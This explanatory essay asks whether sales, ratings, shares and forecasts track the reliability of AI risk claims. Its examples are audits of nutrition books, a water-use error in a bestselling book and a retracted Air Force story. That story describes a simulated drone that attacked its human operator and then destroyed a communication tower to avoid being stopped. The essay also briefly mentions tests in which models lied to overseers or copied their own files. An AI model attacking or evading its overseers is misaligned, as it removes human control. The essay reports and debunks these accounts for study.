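# How well popularity and market signals track the reliability of AI risk information

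## What it means for a signal to track reliability

Most people learn about the risks of artificial intelligence through news articles, books, social media posts, papers and forecasts. Few can check the claims themselves, so they rely on signals, which are easily observed features of a claim or its source. Popularity signals, such as sales, star ratings, shares and citations, measure attention or approval. Market signals come from trading prices, for instance in a prediction market, where contracts pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A forecaster's past record is also a signal. AI systems that search the web for a user also need to rank what they find, and often have only these same features to go on.

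A claim's reliability is how likely it is to be true as stated, given everything anyone could check. A signal tracks reliability if claims that carry it are true more often than claims that lack it. Testing this requires ground truth, an independent check to compare the signal against. The quality of that check varies considerably across the nine cases that follow: bestselling nutrition books, two mistaken AI risk claims, star ratings, citation counts, forecasts of replications, prediction-market prices, interest rates, expert forecasters, and AI systems as judges.

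### Four kinds of claim

Some claims about AI risk concern facts that are already on record, such as how much water a data center used last year. Meter readings, bills and permits can settle these claims at once. The obstacle is getting those records, and sometimes defining what to count, since a figure for the building alone leaves out the water used by the power plants that supply its electricity.

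Experimental findings, such as that a model lied to its overseer or copied its own files during a test, are a different case. The Center for Open Science distinguishes three ways a finding can hold up in *SCORE*, its program for checking social and behavioral research. A finding is reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result, robust if other defensible analyses of those data give that result, and replicable if new data give it. For an AI test, these checks would mean recounting the original transcripts, scoring them by another reasonable rule, and running the test again. Replication is the most demanding check, and it is complicated with AI because the company may have withdrawn the model and its successor may behave differently. Even a finding that passes all three checks does not establish how the model would behave outside the test.

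A dated forecast can be checked reliably only once its date arrives. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gives the example of the statement that an eclipse will occur over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130. In 2000 only a specialist could judge that statement, but on the day itself anyone there can look up and check. Laypeople can therefore build up a record of who was right about matters they could not have judged in advance. This method needs questions worded so that nobody can dispute the outcome, and it needs many of them, because one event cannot show whether 70% was the right probability for it.

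Claims about distant or unrepeatable events, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100, have no usable ground truth. Nobody would be alive to check the forecasts if extinction happened, and survival would fit a forecast of 5% nearly as well as a forecast of 0.1%. Forecasts can still be checked indirectly, by whether a person's estimates are consistent with one another, whether intermediate steps in the argument come true, and whether the same person forecasts nearer events well. The last check assumes that skill at short-range forecasting carries over to long-range forecasting, which no one can test before the long-range questions resolve.

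Many statements combine different kinds of claims. "Models already deceive their testers, so there is a one in ten chance of catastrophe this century" combines an experimental finding with a forecast about an unrepeatable event. A successful replication would support only the claim about deception.

### Measuring how much a signal tells

In a hypothetical set of 200 claims about AI, 100 are reliable. The base rate, the share of reliable claims before anyone looks at a signal, is 50%. The signal is wide sharing on social media, and 60 of the reliable claims and 50 of the unreliable ones are widely shared. The likelihood ratio is the share of reliable claims that have the signal divided by the share of unreliable claims that have it, which here is 60% divided by 50%, or 1.2.

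Of the 110 widely shared claims, 60 are reliable, so learning that a claim has spread widely raises the probability that it is reliable from 50% to 60/110, or about 54.5%. Learning that it has not spread widely lowers the probability to 40/90, or about 44%. Bayes' theorem gives the same 54.5% using odds. A probability of 50% is odds of 1:1, and multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 1.2 gives odds of 1.2:1, which is a probability of 1.2/2.2. If only 10% of the claims had been reliable at the outset, wide sharing would have raised the odds from 1:9 to 1.2:9, and the probability from 10% to just under 12%.

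Two other measures describe the same weak relationship on different scales. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no linear relationship. In the example, scoring each claim 1 or 0 for reliability and 1 or 0 for wide sharing gives a correlation of about 0.10. The AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen reliable item above a randomly chosen unreliable one, with ties counting half. The curve is a plot used in radiology, and *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains why the area under it equals that chance. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1.0 is perfect. If we pair each reliable claim in the invented example with each unreliable one, the signal orders 30% of the pairs correctly, orders 20% wrongly and ties on the other half, which gives an AUC of 0.55.

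AUC does not depend on the base rate, so a high value can mislead. A signal that appears with 90% of reliable claims and 10% of unreliable ones has an AUC of 0.90 and a likelihood ratio of 9. If only one claim in a hundred is reliable, a claim with this signal has only about an 8% chance of being reliable.

Probability forecasts need their own measures of reliability. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster gives 70% to each of 50 events and 35 of them happen, the forecaster is calibrated at that level; if only 20 happen, the forecaster was overconfident. But calibration alone doesn't make forecasts informative. Where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

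The Brier score penalizes both failings. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, devised it for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had been tempted to play the scoring system instead of reporting what they expected. His formula removes the temptation. A forecaster who believes 70% and reports 70% can expect a score of 0.21, while one who believes 70% and reports certainty can expect 0.30. (Brier added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his original scale runs from 0 to 2 and gives double these values.)

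The Brier score is little help in judging forecasts of very rare events. If no extinction occurs, a forecaster who gave it a 5% chance scores 0.0025 and one who gave it 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are close to zero, which is perfect, although the forecasts differ by a factor of fifty.

### Looking only at the successes

Studies of successful items often supply neither of the two numbers needed for a likelihood ratio. Suppose an audit of 20 bestselling books finds ten unreliable. That result helps a reader judge how far to trust a bestseller, but it doesn't show whether bestsellers are more or less reliable than books that sold badly, because nobody audited those.

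Comparing successful items only with one another causes a different problem, which statisticians call range restriction. Dunbar and Linn (1991), in *Range Restriction Adjustments in the Prediction of Military Job Performance*, calculated its effect for two hypothetical tests. Among all applicants, the first test correlates .50 with later performance and the second .45. If the military admits only the top 30% on the first test, the correlations among those admitted fall to .29 for the first test and .33 for the second. If it admits only the top 5%, they fall to .21 and .30. The first test now looks like the worse predictor only because the military used it to select applicants. Similarly, a study of only highly cited papers would tend to understate how well citations track reliability across all papers.

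A standard formula can correct much of the drop in correlation that comes from looking only at high scorers. In another of their examples, the true correlation is .60, but the upper half of the sample shows .398, and the formula raises the estimate to .577. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with even scatter. It also requires the spread of scores in the full population, and those data are often missing for books and posts that no one noticed.

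Differences in rank can carry almost no information among the highest-ranked items. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) models a measure as the sum of the thing one cares about (the goal) and a discrepancy. If both follow normal distributions, the correlation between measure and goal among items that score above a cutoff shrinks toward zero as the cutoff rises. The average level of the goal among those items still rises, provided the goal varies more than the discrepancy. Under those conditions, a reader would be right to prefer a top-20 book to an obscure one but would have almost no reason to prefer number one to number twenty.

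### Counting copies as confirmation

A reader rarely meets one signal at a time. Twelve independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.2, would lift a 50% belief to about 90%, so weak evidence can add up. It adds up only if the signals are independent in the right sense, and Goldman gives the condition exactly. Let X and Y be two sources that both assert a claim H. The likelihood ratio for the pair is

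P(X asserts H | H true) / P(X asserts H | H false) × P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H true) / P(Y agrees | X asserts H, H false)

The first fraction is the evidence from X alone. If Y repeats whatever X asserts, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so Y adds no evidence. If Y repeats X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, the two probabilities still cancel. Twelve posts that all repeat one press release in this way leave the reader at 54.5%.

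Philosophers dispute how widely the principle applies. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, argues that it is false in general and that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who copy a source may have vetted it first, in which case their agreement is evidence that the source is good. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, accepts Lackey's point and proposes a test that accommodates it, in which the agreement of several people counts as one opinion when an observer could have predicted it with certainty. By this test, a bot that reposts everything adds no evidence, but an editor who would have rejected a poor source does.

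Barnett's test also detects dependence between people who haven't copied each other. In his example, one person judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, and millions of others judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. If the one person calls a chicken female and the millions call it male, the two answers are equally likely to be right, because the millions have all applied the same method to the same bird. A hundred commentators who all reason from the same AI benchmark are in much the same position as the millions.

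Copying can mislead people even when each of them reasons well. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another whether to adopt something. Suppose they are deciding whether to pass on a claim that is true but that, at the outset, they consider as likely to be false as true. Each person has a private hint that is right with probability 0.6, and sees what earlier people did but not their hints.

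The first person follows their own hint. The second person makes the same choice if their hint agrees with it, and tosses a coin if it conflicts, because the evidence is then balanced. Once two people have passed the claim on, a contrary hint doesn't outweigh their example, so the third person passes it on regardless. Because that choice reveals nothing about the third person's hint, the fourth person is in the same position, as is everyone after them, in what is called an informational cascade.

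Both hints are right 36% of the time. In another 24% of cases the first is right and the second wrong, and in half of those the coin favors the claim. A correct cascade therefore starts after two people with probability 48%. By the same reasoning, a wrong one starts with probability 28%. In the remaining 24% of cases the two people split and the next pair starts over. In the long run, 48/76 of the queues, or about 63%, settle on the truth. Even a queue of a million people is therefore wrong about 37% of the time, barely better than the 40% for one person going by a private hint. If 101 people had each reported their own hint and taken a majority vote, they would have been wrong about 2% of the time.

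Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a running total, such as an aggregate sales figure, can start a cascade even if nobody watches the whole queue, so the model is relevant to bestseller lists and share counts. Cascades are also fragile. They rest on so little information that a modest published audit can undo a consensus of millions. When each person's hint is right 75% of the time, 81% of queues end up correct. That figure rises to 98% if an average of ten extra hints per thousand people become public, each no more accurate than one person's own.

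The result depends on people having only a few options. When they can choose from a continuous range of actions, their behavior generally converges on the right one, a finding that Bikhchandani and colleagues credit to Lee. Sharing or ignoring a post is a choice between two options, so it reveals less of what a person knows than a stated probability or the size of a bet.

### Aiming at the signal

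The invented sharing example has so far assumed that nobody tries to exploit the signal. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Goodhart's law is now usually summarized as the idea that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the example, 60% of reliable claims and 50% of unreliable ones are widely shared, a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If people who make unreliable claims learn what makes posts spread, and 60% of their claims become widely shared, the ratio falls to 1 and the signal is worthless. If 75% do, the ratio falls to 0.8, and wide sharing becomes a mild reason to doubt a claim.

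*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can stop tracking its goal. The first two can occur even if no one tries to influence the measure. In the regressional variant, choosing the highest scorers also selects for luck. In the extremal variant, a relationship observed in the ordinary range may fail outside it. For example, modest sales might reflect a book's quality, while enormous sales reflect its publicity budget. In the causal variant, someone raises the measure directly without advancing the goal. An editor who requires three references for every claim gets more references, but their presence no longer separates careful authors from careless ones. In the adversarial variant, other people with their own aims learn which signs readers trust and then produce them.

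El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often the discrepancy takes extreme values. If the discrepancy is occasionally enormous, a very high score is more likely to come from it than from the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case in which the average level of the goal falls toward its minimum as the measure climbs, but they do so by tying large discrepancies to low values of the goal, and real signals need not behave that way. The discrepancy between share counts and accuracy plausibly has a heavy tail, since a few posts draw vastly more attention than the rest for reasons that have little to do with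 accuracy. A record of dated forecasts is harder to inflate because the forecaster seldom controls the outcome, but a forecaster can still raise their score by picking easy questions.

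## Bestselling nutrition books checked by experts

Popular nutrition books allow an unusually direct test of whether popularity tracks reliability. They sell in large numbers, few buyers can check the science, and a small group of researchers has scored some of them for accuracy using a published method. The scores can serve as a proxy for reliability, although the researchers' choice of books limits what a comparison with popularity can show.

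### What sales figures and bestseller lists count

Most sales figures for American books come from BookScan, a service that collects data from retailers. Circana, which owns BookScan, says on its *Books* page that the service covers about 85% of trade print sales. Jane Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, notes that the figures leave out e-books, audiobooks, library sales, foreign sales and copies that authors sell directly. The figures also don't show how many buyers read a book or believed it.

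Book sales are extremely uneven. Friedman reproduces sales figures from Kristen McLean, a BookScan analyst, for 45,571 new titles from ten large publishers. Over a year, about 66% of the titles sold fewer than 1,000 copies, and only 163 titles sold 100,000 or more.

The New York Times bestseller list measures only sales in a single week. The paper compiles it from confidential reports by thousands of shops and other sellers, which it does not name, and weights the reports to represent outlets nationwide. When the novelist William Peter Blatty sued in 1983 because his book was missing from the list, the paper successfully argued that the list was an editorial product, not a mathematically objective count.

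A weekly ranking favors books that sell many copies at once over those that sell steadily. *Success in books* (Yucesoy, Wang and colleagues, 2018) matched the hardcover lists from 2008 to 2016 with BookScan data and found that a quarter of the listed books appeared for only one week. One memoir, *The Slippery Year*, made the list but sold fewer than 5,000 copies in its first year. *Grain Brain*, by the neurologist David Perlmutter, blames carbohydrates and gluten for brain disease. Its sales peaked in December, when competing books also sell best, and it dropped off the list despite selling well. For most books, though, a better peak rank went with higher sales over the year.

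Authors can also buy their way onto the list. In *Here's how the NYT crafts bestseller lists* (Horowitz-Ghazi, 2026), Laura McGrath, a Temple University professor who teaches the history of bestsellers, describes how the novelist Jacqueline Susann worked out in 1966 which shops reported to the Times, then bought copies there and sent readers to do the same. In 1995, *The Discipline of Market Leaders* was found to have been bought in large numbers by a firm its authors had hired for the purpose. The Times responded by printing a dagger beside titles with detected bulk sales. Patrick Healy, the editor who oversees the list team, acknowledges that people still try to game the list, and says the paper's analysis is meant to capture "organic demand".

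McGrath adds that being on the list itself raises sales. A bulk buyer can therefore in effect pay to start an informational cascade, in which a purchased ranking becomes a genuine one.

### A hundred bestsellers and their authors

In *Science, advocacy, and quackery in nutritional books*, Marton, Wang and colleagues (2020) examined what bestselling nutrition books promise and who writes them. They ranked titles in the "Health and Fitness" category by sales from 2008 to 2015 and found 100 books mainly about nutrition among the top 227. They left out recipe collections, books on exercise, pregnancy or beauty, and books that mixed nutrition with other themes. For books with several editions, they counted only the one that sold best. Sales of the 100 books ranged from 23,228 to 730,901 copies, with a median of 55,735.

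The 100 books had 83 individual authors. Of these, 28 were physicians, three were dietitians, and about half had no graduate degree. The others included actors, bloggers, a firefighter and a professional pool player. Twenty authors had or claimed a university affiliation, but Marton and colleagues could confirm a current post for only seven, one of whom taught non-fiction writing. Academic standing did not guarantee sound work, since one of the university authors had 28 retracted papers.

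The team assessed the books' content by reading their summaries on Google Books. Eighty mentioned weight loss or weight management, and 31 promised to prevent or cure disease, most often diabetes (15 books), heart disease (12), cancer (11) and dementia (8). Their dietary advice conflicted. Six summaries advised eating few or no carbohydrates and one advised eating a lot of them. Two ruled out dairy products and three recommended them. One told readers to count calories and eight told them not to.

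When two books give opposite advice to the same reader, at least one of them is wrong, so contradictions reveal errors without anyone having to settle the science. But they prove only a few errors, since the disagreement over calories shows that at least one of nine books is wrong, and the one over dairy that at least two of five are. Marton and colleagues go further and think "probably the large majority" of the books contain substantial misinformation. This is an expert opinion rather than a measurement, because they did not score the books' claims one by one.

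The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows who writes the Google Books summaries or how faithfully they reflect the books. The summaries are also meant to sell the books, so they may overstate what the text claims. The researchers did search the full text of seven of the ten top sellers for mentions of systematic reviews, meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier studies) and randomized trials. Only one book cited any meta-analyses of nutrition research, and three cited randomized trials. This suggests that the books made little use of the strongest evidence, but a word search can't show whether their advice was right.

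### How Red Pen Reviews scores a book

Red Pen Reviews, a nonprofit funded by reader donations, checks popular nutrition books. It traces the idea to Seth Yoder, a nutrition scientist who looked up every reference in popular diet books. He found widespread misuse of evidence, but the work took so long that he could publish only one or two reviews a year. Stephan Guyenet, a neuroscientist by training, assembled a team to design a faster method. One expert now writes each review and a second checks it.

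Red Pen Reviews' *Full Scoring Rubric* sets out the procedure. The reviewer first picks the three claims most central to the book's argument and gives each a score from 0 to 4 on three questions:

- How well does current evidence support the claim?
- How convincing are the references that the book cites for it?
- Does the strength of the claim match the strength of the evidence?

The average of these nine scores is the book's scientific accuracy.

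Next, the reviewer uses a random number generator to pick ten references from the book and scores each from 0 to 4 for how well it supports the passage that cites it. The reviewer then scores a third category, healthfulness, which is whether the advice would improve the condition the book targets, improve general health and supply enough nutrients. The reviewer converts each category's average to a percentage, with 4 as 100%, and the overall score is the average of the three percentages.

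Red Pen Reviews' review of *Good Energy*, a recent bestseller by Casey Means, who was then the nominee for US surgeon general, and Calley Means, illustrates the scoring. Out of 4, the reviewers gave 3 to the claim that poor metabolic health causes cardiovascular disease, 2 to the claim that it causes depression, and 4 to the claim that added sugar contributes to poor metabolic health, for an average of 3, or 75%. The book's ten references averaged 3.1, or 78%. The lowest scored 1 because the book cited a paper to show that Americans eat "astronomically more sugar" than a century ago, but the paper reports similar intake then and now. Healthfulness scored 83%, and the three percentages averaged to an overall score of 79%.

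This review scored each claim on only the first of the rubric's three questions. The reviewers thought the book's statement about deaths from sugar was overstated, but did not lower the claim's score for it. The rubric's third question covers that kind of exaggeration, so the full procedure might have produced a lower score. Scores from different years may therefore not be strictly comparable.

### Accuracy scores and reader ratings

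In *Read This, Not That*, Guyenet summarized the 18 reviews that Red Pen Reviews had published by around the end of 2022. Scientific accuracy ranged from 20% to 95% and averaged 48%, which on the original scale means the evidence only weakly supported the typical claim. Reference accuracy averaged 65% and healthfulness 67%. Guyenet found no correlation between a book's overall score and its Amazon rating.

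By June 2026, Red Pen Reviews' *Our Reviews* page had grown to 28 books, with overall scores from 38% to 97% and a mean of 63%. Eight books scored in the band the organization calls high quality (75% or more), and eight in the low band (under 50%). Red Pen Reviews' category scores for some of the best-known titles are as follows.

| Book | Scientific accuracy | Reference accuracy | Healthfulness | Overall |
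|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Eat, Drink, and Be Healthy* | 95% | 95% | 100% | 97% |
| *Good Energy* | 75% | 78% | 83% | 79% |
| *Outlive* | 83% | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| *The Ultimate Volumetrics Diet* | 80% | 25% | 93% | 66% |
| *The China Study* | 48% | 85% | 58% | 64% |
| *The Obesity Code* | 31% | 73% | 75% | 60% |
| *The Plant Paradox* | 26% | 63% | 58% | 49% |
| *Grain Brain* | 20% | 63% | 50% | 44% |
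| *The Carnivore Code* | 28% | 60% | 25% | 38% |

*Grain Brain* sold far more copies than you would expect from its list rank, and it has the lowest scientific accuracy in the table. It shows that high sales don't guarantee accuracy, but one book isn't enough to show that books with high sales tend to be less accurate.

Credentials are a poor guide to the accuracy of these books. Walter Willett, who wrote the most accurate one, is a medical doctor, but medical doctors also wrote *Grain Brain*, as well as *The Obesity Code*, *The Plant Paradox* and *The Carnivore Code*, three books that each score below 35% for scientific accuracy.

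Footnotes can also mislead. In *The China Study*, most of the sampled references supported the sentences that cited them, but the central claims scored 48%. A book can report each study fairly and still draw a conclusion that the studies don't justify. Across 20 of the reviewed books, the correlation between reference accuracy and scientific accuracy is about 0.39, but with so few books, the true figure could be anywhere from roughly zero to 0.7.

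Guyenet also argues that popularity and accuracy are likely to diverge because novel and exaggerated claims attract attention, publishers rarely check facts, and most readers can't tell when a book is wrong. He compares *Why Calories Count*, which defends the standard view that calorie intake affects body weight, with *The Calorie Myth*, which disputes it. In December 2022, *The Calorie Myth* had 802 Amazon ratings, compared with 58 for *Why Calories Count*, and a much better sales rank. His explanation is plausible, but one pair of books chosen to illustrate it doesn't test it, and neither book is among the 28 that Red Pen Reviews has scored.

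### What 18 popular books can establish

Guyenet's sample of 18 books showed no correlation, but it is too small to rule out a moderate one. Even if the correlation in the sample was exactly zero, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.47 and 0.47. Amazon ratings might therefore be moderately informative about nutrition books, or moderately misleading. The sample does make it unlikely that the relationship is strong enough to justify choosing a diet book by its rating.

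All 18 books were already popular, so range restriction may have hidden a relationship that holds across nutrition books as a whole. The books also weren't a random sample. The reviewers chose *Good Energy* because of its authors' influence on government, and according to Red Pen Reviews' *Sorting Fact from Fiction in Health Literature*, funding drives paid for the reviews of *Outlive* and *The Proof Is in the Plants*. The average scientific accuracy score of 48% is a reasonable warning about famous diet books, but it isn't the base rate for the genre.

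The result for Amazon ratings is based on the overall score, two-thirds of which comes from references and healthfulness. *The Obesity Code*, for example, scores 60% overall but only 31% for scientific accuracy. The correlation with scientific accuracy alone could be different.

The audit's scores are also noisy. The ten reference scores for *Good Energy* vary enough that a new sample of ten could easily have changed its reference accuracy by nine percentage points. Changing the score of one of its three claims by one point would have changed its scientific accuracy by eight percentage points. Such random error pulls a measured correlation toward zero, so imprecise scoring may partly explain the missing relationship.

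Some of the scores also depend on how the reviewer interprets a book. *Metabolical*, by Robert Lustig, tells readers to avoid all processed food, and the reviewers gave it 2 out of 4 for nutrient adequacy. Advocates of carnivore and low-carbohydrate diets attacked the review on social media. In Red Pen Reviews' *Response to the social media storm over our review of Metabolical*, Guyenet explains that the book never defines "processed" consistently, and that the term can cover canned beans and iodized salt as well as snack foods. The reviewers would have agreed with the book if it had clearly meant ultra-processed food. They reworded their summary but kept the score. Their reasoning is public, but another expert could have read the advice more charitably. The second reviewer checks the first one's work instead of scoring the book independently, so the method doesn't measure how much two experts'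 scores would differ.

### A better sample, and books about AI

A better study would start from all the nutrition books published in a given year, including those that hardly sold. Detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with reasonable confidence takes about 85 books, and a correlation of 0.1 takes nearly 800. Because blockbusters are so rare, the researchers would need to sample separately from low, middle and high sellers, then weight the results to match the true proportions. At the rates in McLean's count, a simple random sample of 85 titles would include a book with 100,000 sales less than a third of the time. Two reviewers should score each book without knowing its sales or ratings, using claims they draw at random from a list of its main ones.

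The obstacle is the labor each review takes. Red Pen Reviews published its 28 reviews between May 2018 and December 2025, and at that pace reviewing 85 books would take more than twenty years.

The same design could work for books about AI, but the result might differ. Someone who follows a diet for six months learns whether they lost weight and may rate the book accordingly, but readers of books about catastrophic risk get no such feedback, which suggests that their ratings would track accuracy even less well. On the other hand, Guyenet observes that errors in diet books rarely hurt their authors, whereas AI companies and rival commentators have reason to check books that criticize them. For example, a critic found an error in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*.

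The scoring would need to change too. Under the Red Pen rubric, a claim that the evidence neither supports nor undermines gets 1 out of 4. A forecast of human extinction would probably get that score whether it was right or wrong, so a book full of long-range forecasts would look inaccurate only because nobody can check them yet. An audit of AI books would have to score recorded facts and experimental findings separately from forecasts. It would also have to date its verdicts, since a statement about what AI systems cannot do may be correct when written but false by the time the book is published.

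## Two widely repeated AI risk claims that were wrong

Red Pen Reviews scores only nutrition books, so readers of AI books have no comparable accuracy scores. They can still trace a single claim from its source to its correction and see how its popularity changed along the way. Two false claims are unusually easy to trace. One is a bestselling book's figure for a data center's water use, and the other is a story about a military drone that attacked its operator.

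### A thousand times too much water

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, a critical history of OpenAI published in May 2025, became a bestseller and won prizes. One chapter describes a campaign against a data center that Google proposed to build in Cerrillos, in the Santiago area of Chile. Hao wrote that the center could use more than a thousand times as much water as Cerrillos's entire population of about 88,000 people.

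*Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use* (Andy Masley, 2025) quotes the endnote that explains the calculation. Google's environmental filing gave a figure of 169 liters of drinking water per second, or 5,329,584,000 liters a year. The local water authority had apparently put the residents' use in 2019 at 5,097,946 liters, which gives a ratio of 1,045.

The division is right, but the second number is impossible. Divided among 88,000 people over a year, it comes to about 0.16 liters per person per day, less than a cup. Masley, who runs an effective altruism organization in Washington, pointed out in November 2025 that no one could survive on so little. He had also found a local document on the water system that serves Cerrillos, neighboring Maipú and part of a third municipality. According to the document, the whole system used 54,148,639 cubic meters in 2019. Cerrillos accounts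 for about a tenth of that, or roughly 5.4 million, which is very close to the number in the book. The authority's figure was therefore almost certainly in cubic meters, each of which is 1,000 liters.

Hao (2025) confirmed this in a correction on December 17. In the correct units, the residents used 5,097,946,720 liters, or about 159 liters per person per day, and the ratio falls from 1,045 to 1.045. In the corrected sentence, the data center could use more water than the whole population of Cerrillos.

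Masley's estimate is much lower, for two reasons. First, 169 liters per second is the most Google would have been allowed to draw. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, have the same daily maximum and used only about 20% of it. Masley rounded that up and assumed that the Chilean center would use a million gallons, or 3.8 million liters, a day. Second, he compared this with the whole water system's supply, which serves about 650,000 people and probably businesses too. He concluded that the center would have raised the system's demand by 3%. His post contains an arithmetic error, since 3.8 million liters a day is about 1.39 billion liters a year, not 1.77 billion, and the increase should be about 2.6%.

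The two choices produce four possible answers to the question of how much water the center would have used.

| | As a share of household use in Cerrillos | As a share of the whole water system |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted maximum (5.33 billion liters a year) | 105% | 9.8% |
| Masley's likely use (1.39 billion liters a year) | 27% | 2.6% |

Hao's corrected figure is in the top left and Masley's is in the bottom right. The choice of population accounts for more of the gap than the choice of water figure. Hao defends using the permitted maximum by arguing that researchers have not agreed on how far to reduce it to reflect likely use, and that companies can ask for more water later. For example, Amazon asked the government of Aragon in Spain to raise the limit for three existing data centers by 48%. Hao's wording, "could use", is accurate for a maximum. Masley's figure is probably a better guide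 to an ordinary year, although it relies on a single comparison site with a different climate.

Google halted the project after a court ordered it to reconsider the effects of climate change on the local aquifer, according to an article by Molly Taft of WIRED that Undark republished. The facility's actual water use will therefore never be measured. Taft also argues that a facility asking for more water than a whole community's residents use would still be serious in a country with a long drought. The factor of a thousand was an error about a recorded fact, but the remaining disagreement is about a forecast and about which comparison is most useful to readers.

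### Six months of readers and reviewers

In the about six months between the book's publication and Masley's post, the book received nearly 1,000 reviews on Amazon. Masley lists seven publications that recommended it, including *The Economist*, the *Financial Times* and *The New Yorker*. Hao also repeated the claim in an interview with Tech Policy Press, so it reached people who hadn't read the book. Masley believes he was the first to notice the error, although any reader could have found it using the endnote and simple arithmetic.

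More careful scrutiny also failed to catch the error. Hao thanks four fact-checkers in her acknowledgments, and she had doubted the number herself. She and Masley discussed how it got into the book in a public exchange of comments. Before publication, Hao's Chilean collaborator asked the water authority whether it had confused liters with cubic meters, but got no reply. Hao and her collaborator then asked journalists and organizations in Chile who had followed the story, and they corroborated the figure. Hao doesn't explain how these sources knew. If they had all relied on the same document, then by Goldman's formula for two sources, their agreement added no evidence.

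Checking the book against its reference would not have revealed the error either. Hao's correction says the authority's document gave the figures in liters. Masley, who had seen a copy, said Hao's request had asked for liters but the table of answers had no units. In either case, the digits in the book matched those in the source. A reviewer using the Red Pen method could have picked this reference at random and given it full marks.

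That method would have caught a second error in the same chapter. Hao wrote that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. The study she cited projected that AI would *withdraw* that much, mostly for power plants that return most of it to the source. The study's next sentence gave the amount that would evaporate, about 9% as much. Hao changed "consume" to "use" in the same correction.

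The book's popularity helped expose its mistake. Masley read it because people who disagreed with him about water kept telling him to. An obscure book with the same mistake might never have reached a reader willing to check the arithmetic. Wide readership can make a claim more reliable in the long run by exposing it to critics, even if it is no sign of accuracy in the first few months.

### The drone that attacked its operator

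The second claim began with a talk by Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations. He spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on May 23 and 24, 2023. Robinson and Bridgewater (2023) reported his remarks on the society's website in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*.

According to their report, a drone in a simulated test was assigned to find and destroy missile sites, with a human making the final decision to attack. The drone had been trained to treat destroying the sites as the preferred outcome, so it treated the human's refusals as obstacles and attacked the operator. PolitiFact recounts that Hamilton also said the system, after being trained not to kill the operator, destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

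The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted the passage on his blog on June 1, and news sites picked it up. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) describes several Facebook posts and a tweet that people shared hundreds of times.

On June 2, the society added a notice to its report. Hamilton said that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a thought experiment from outside the military. Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek told Full Fact that the service had run no such simulation. Full Fact couldn't check every test the Air Force might have run, and the Air Force had an obvious interest in denying this one. But the only known source for the story had withdrawn it, leaving no evidence that the test took place.

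A reader who judged claims by credentials would have believed this one, because Hamilton was a senior officer describing work in his own field and a professional society had published his account. The many articles and posts added no evidence, since they were all based on his remarks. The reaction of specialists was a better sign, as the BBC reported that several defense and AI experts had been very skeptical from the start.

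Hamilton retracted his claim that the test had taken place but stood by the warning, saying that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". A thought experiment can explain how a badly chosen reward might lead a machine to attack its overseer, but it isn't evidence that any machine has done so. Anyone who took the story for an experimental result was left with false evidence for a concern that may still be justified on other grounds.

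### Whether false stories spread further than true ones

These two examples show that popular claims can be wrong, but not that they usually are. Testing that would require a large set of claims, both true and false.

Vosoughi, Roy and Aral (2018), in *The spread of true and false news online*, assembled the best-known set of this kind. They started with stories that six fact-checking organizations had investigated, and searched Twitter for replies that linked to those organizations' websites. They traced each reply back to the original tweet and collected all its retweets. They call an unbroken chain of retweets from one original tweet a cascade. The data cover about 126,000 cascades between 2006 and 2017, in which about three million people tweeted the stories more than 4.5 million times. The fact-checkers agreed on 95% to 98% of verdicts.

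True stories rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades routinely reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True stories also took about six times as long to reach 1,500 people. Large followings don't explain the gap, because users who spread false stories tended to have fewer followers. After adjusting for followers, activity and other account features, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that false stories were 70% more likely to be retweeted. Removing automated accounts made little difference.

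If comparable accounts post equal numbers of true and false stories, and the false ones get 70% more retweets, then only about 37% of the retweets are of true stories, so a retweet would be a moderate reason to doubt a story.

Vosoughi and colleagues suspect that novelty is part of the explanation. They compared the rumors with a sample of tweets that users had been exposed to in the previous 60 days, and found that false rumors resembled those tweets less than true rumors did. Replies to false rumors also expressed more surprise and disgust. The drone story and the claim that one building needs as much water as a thousand towns both fit this pattern.

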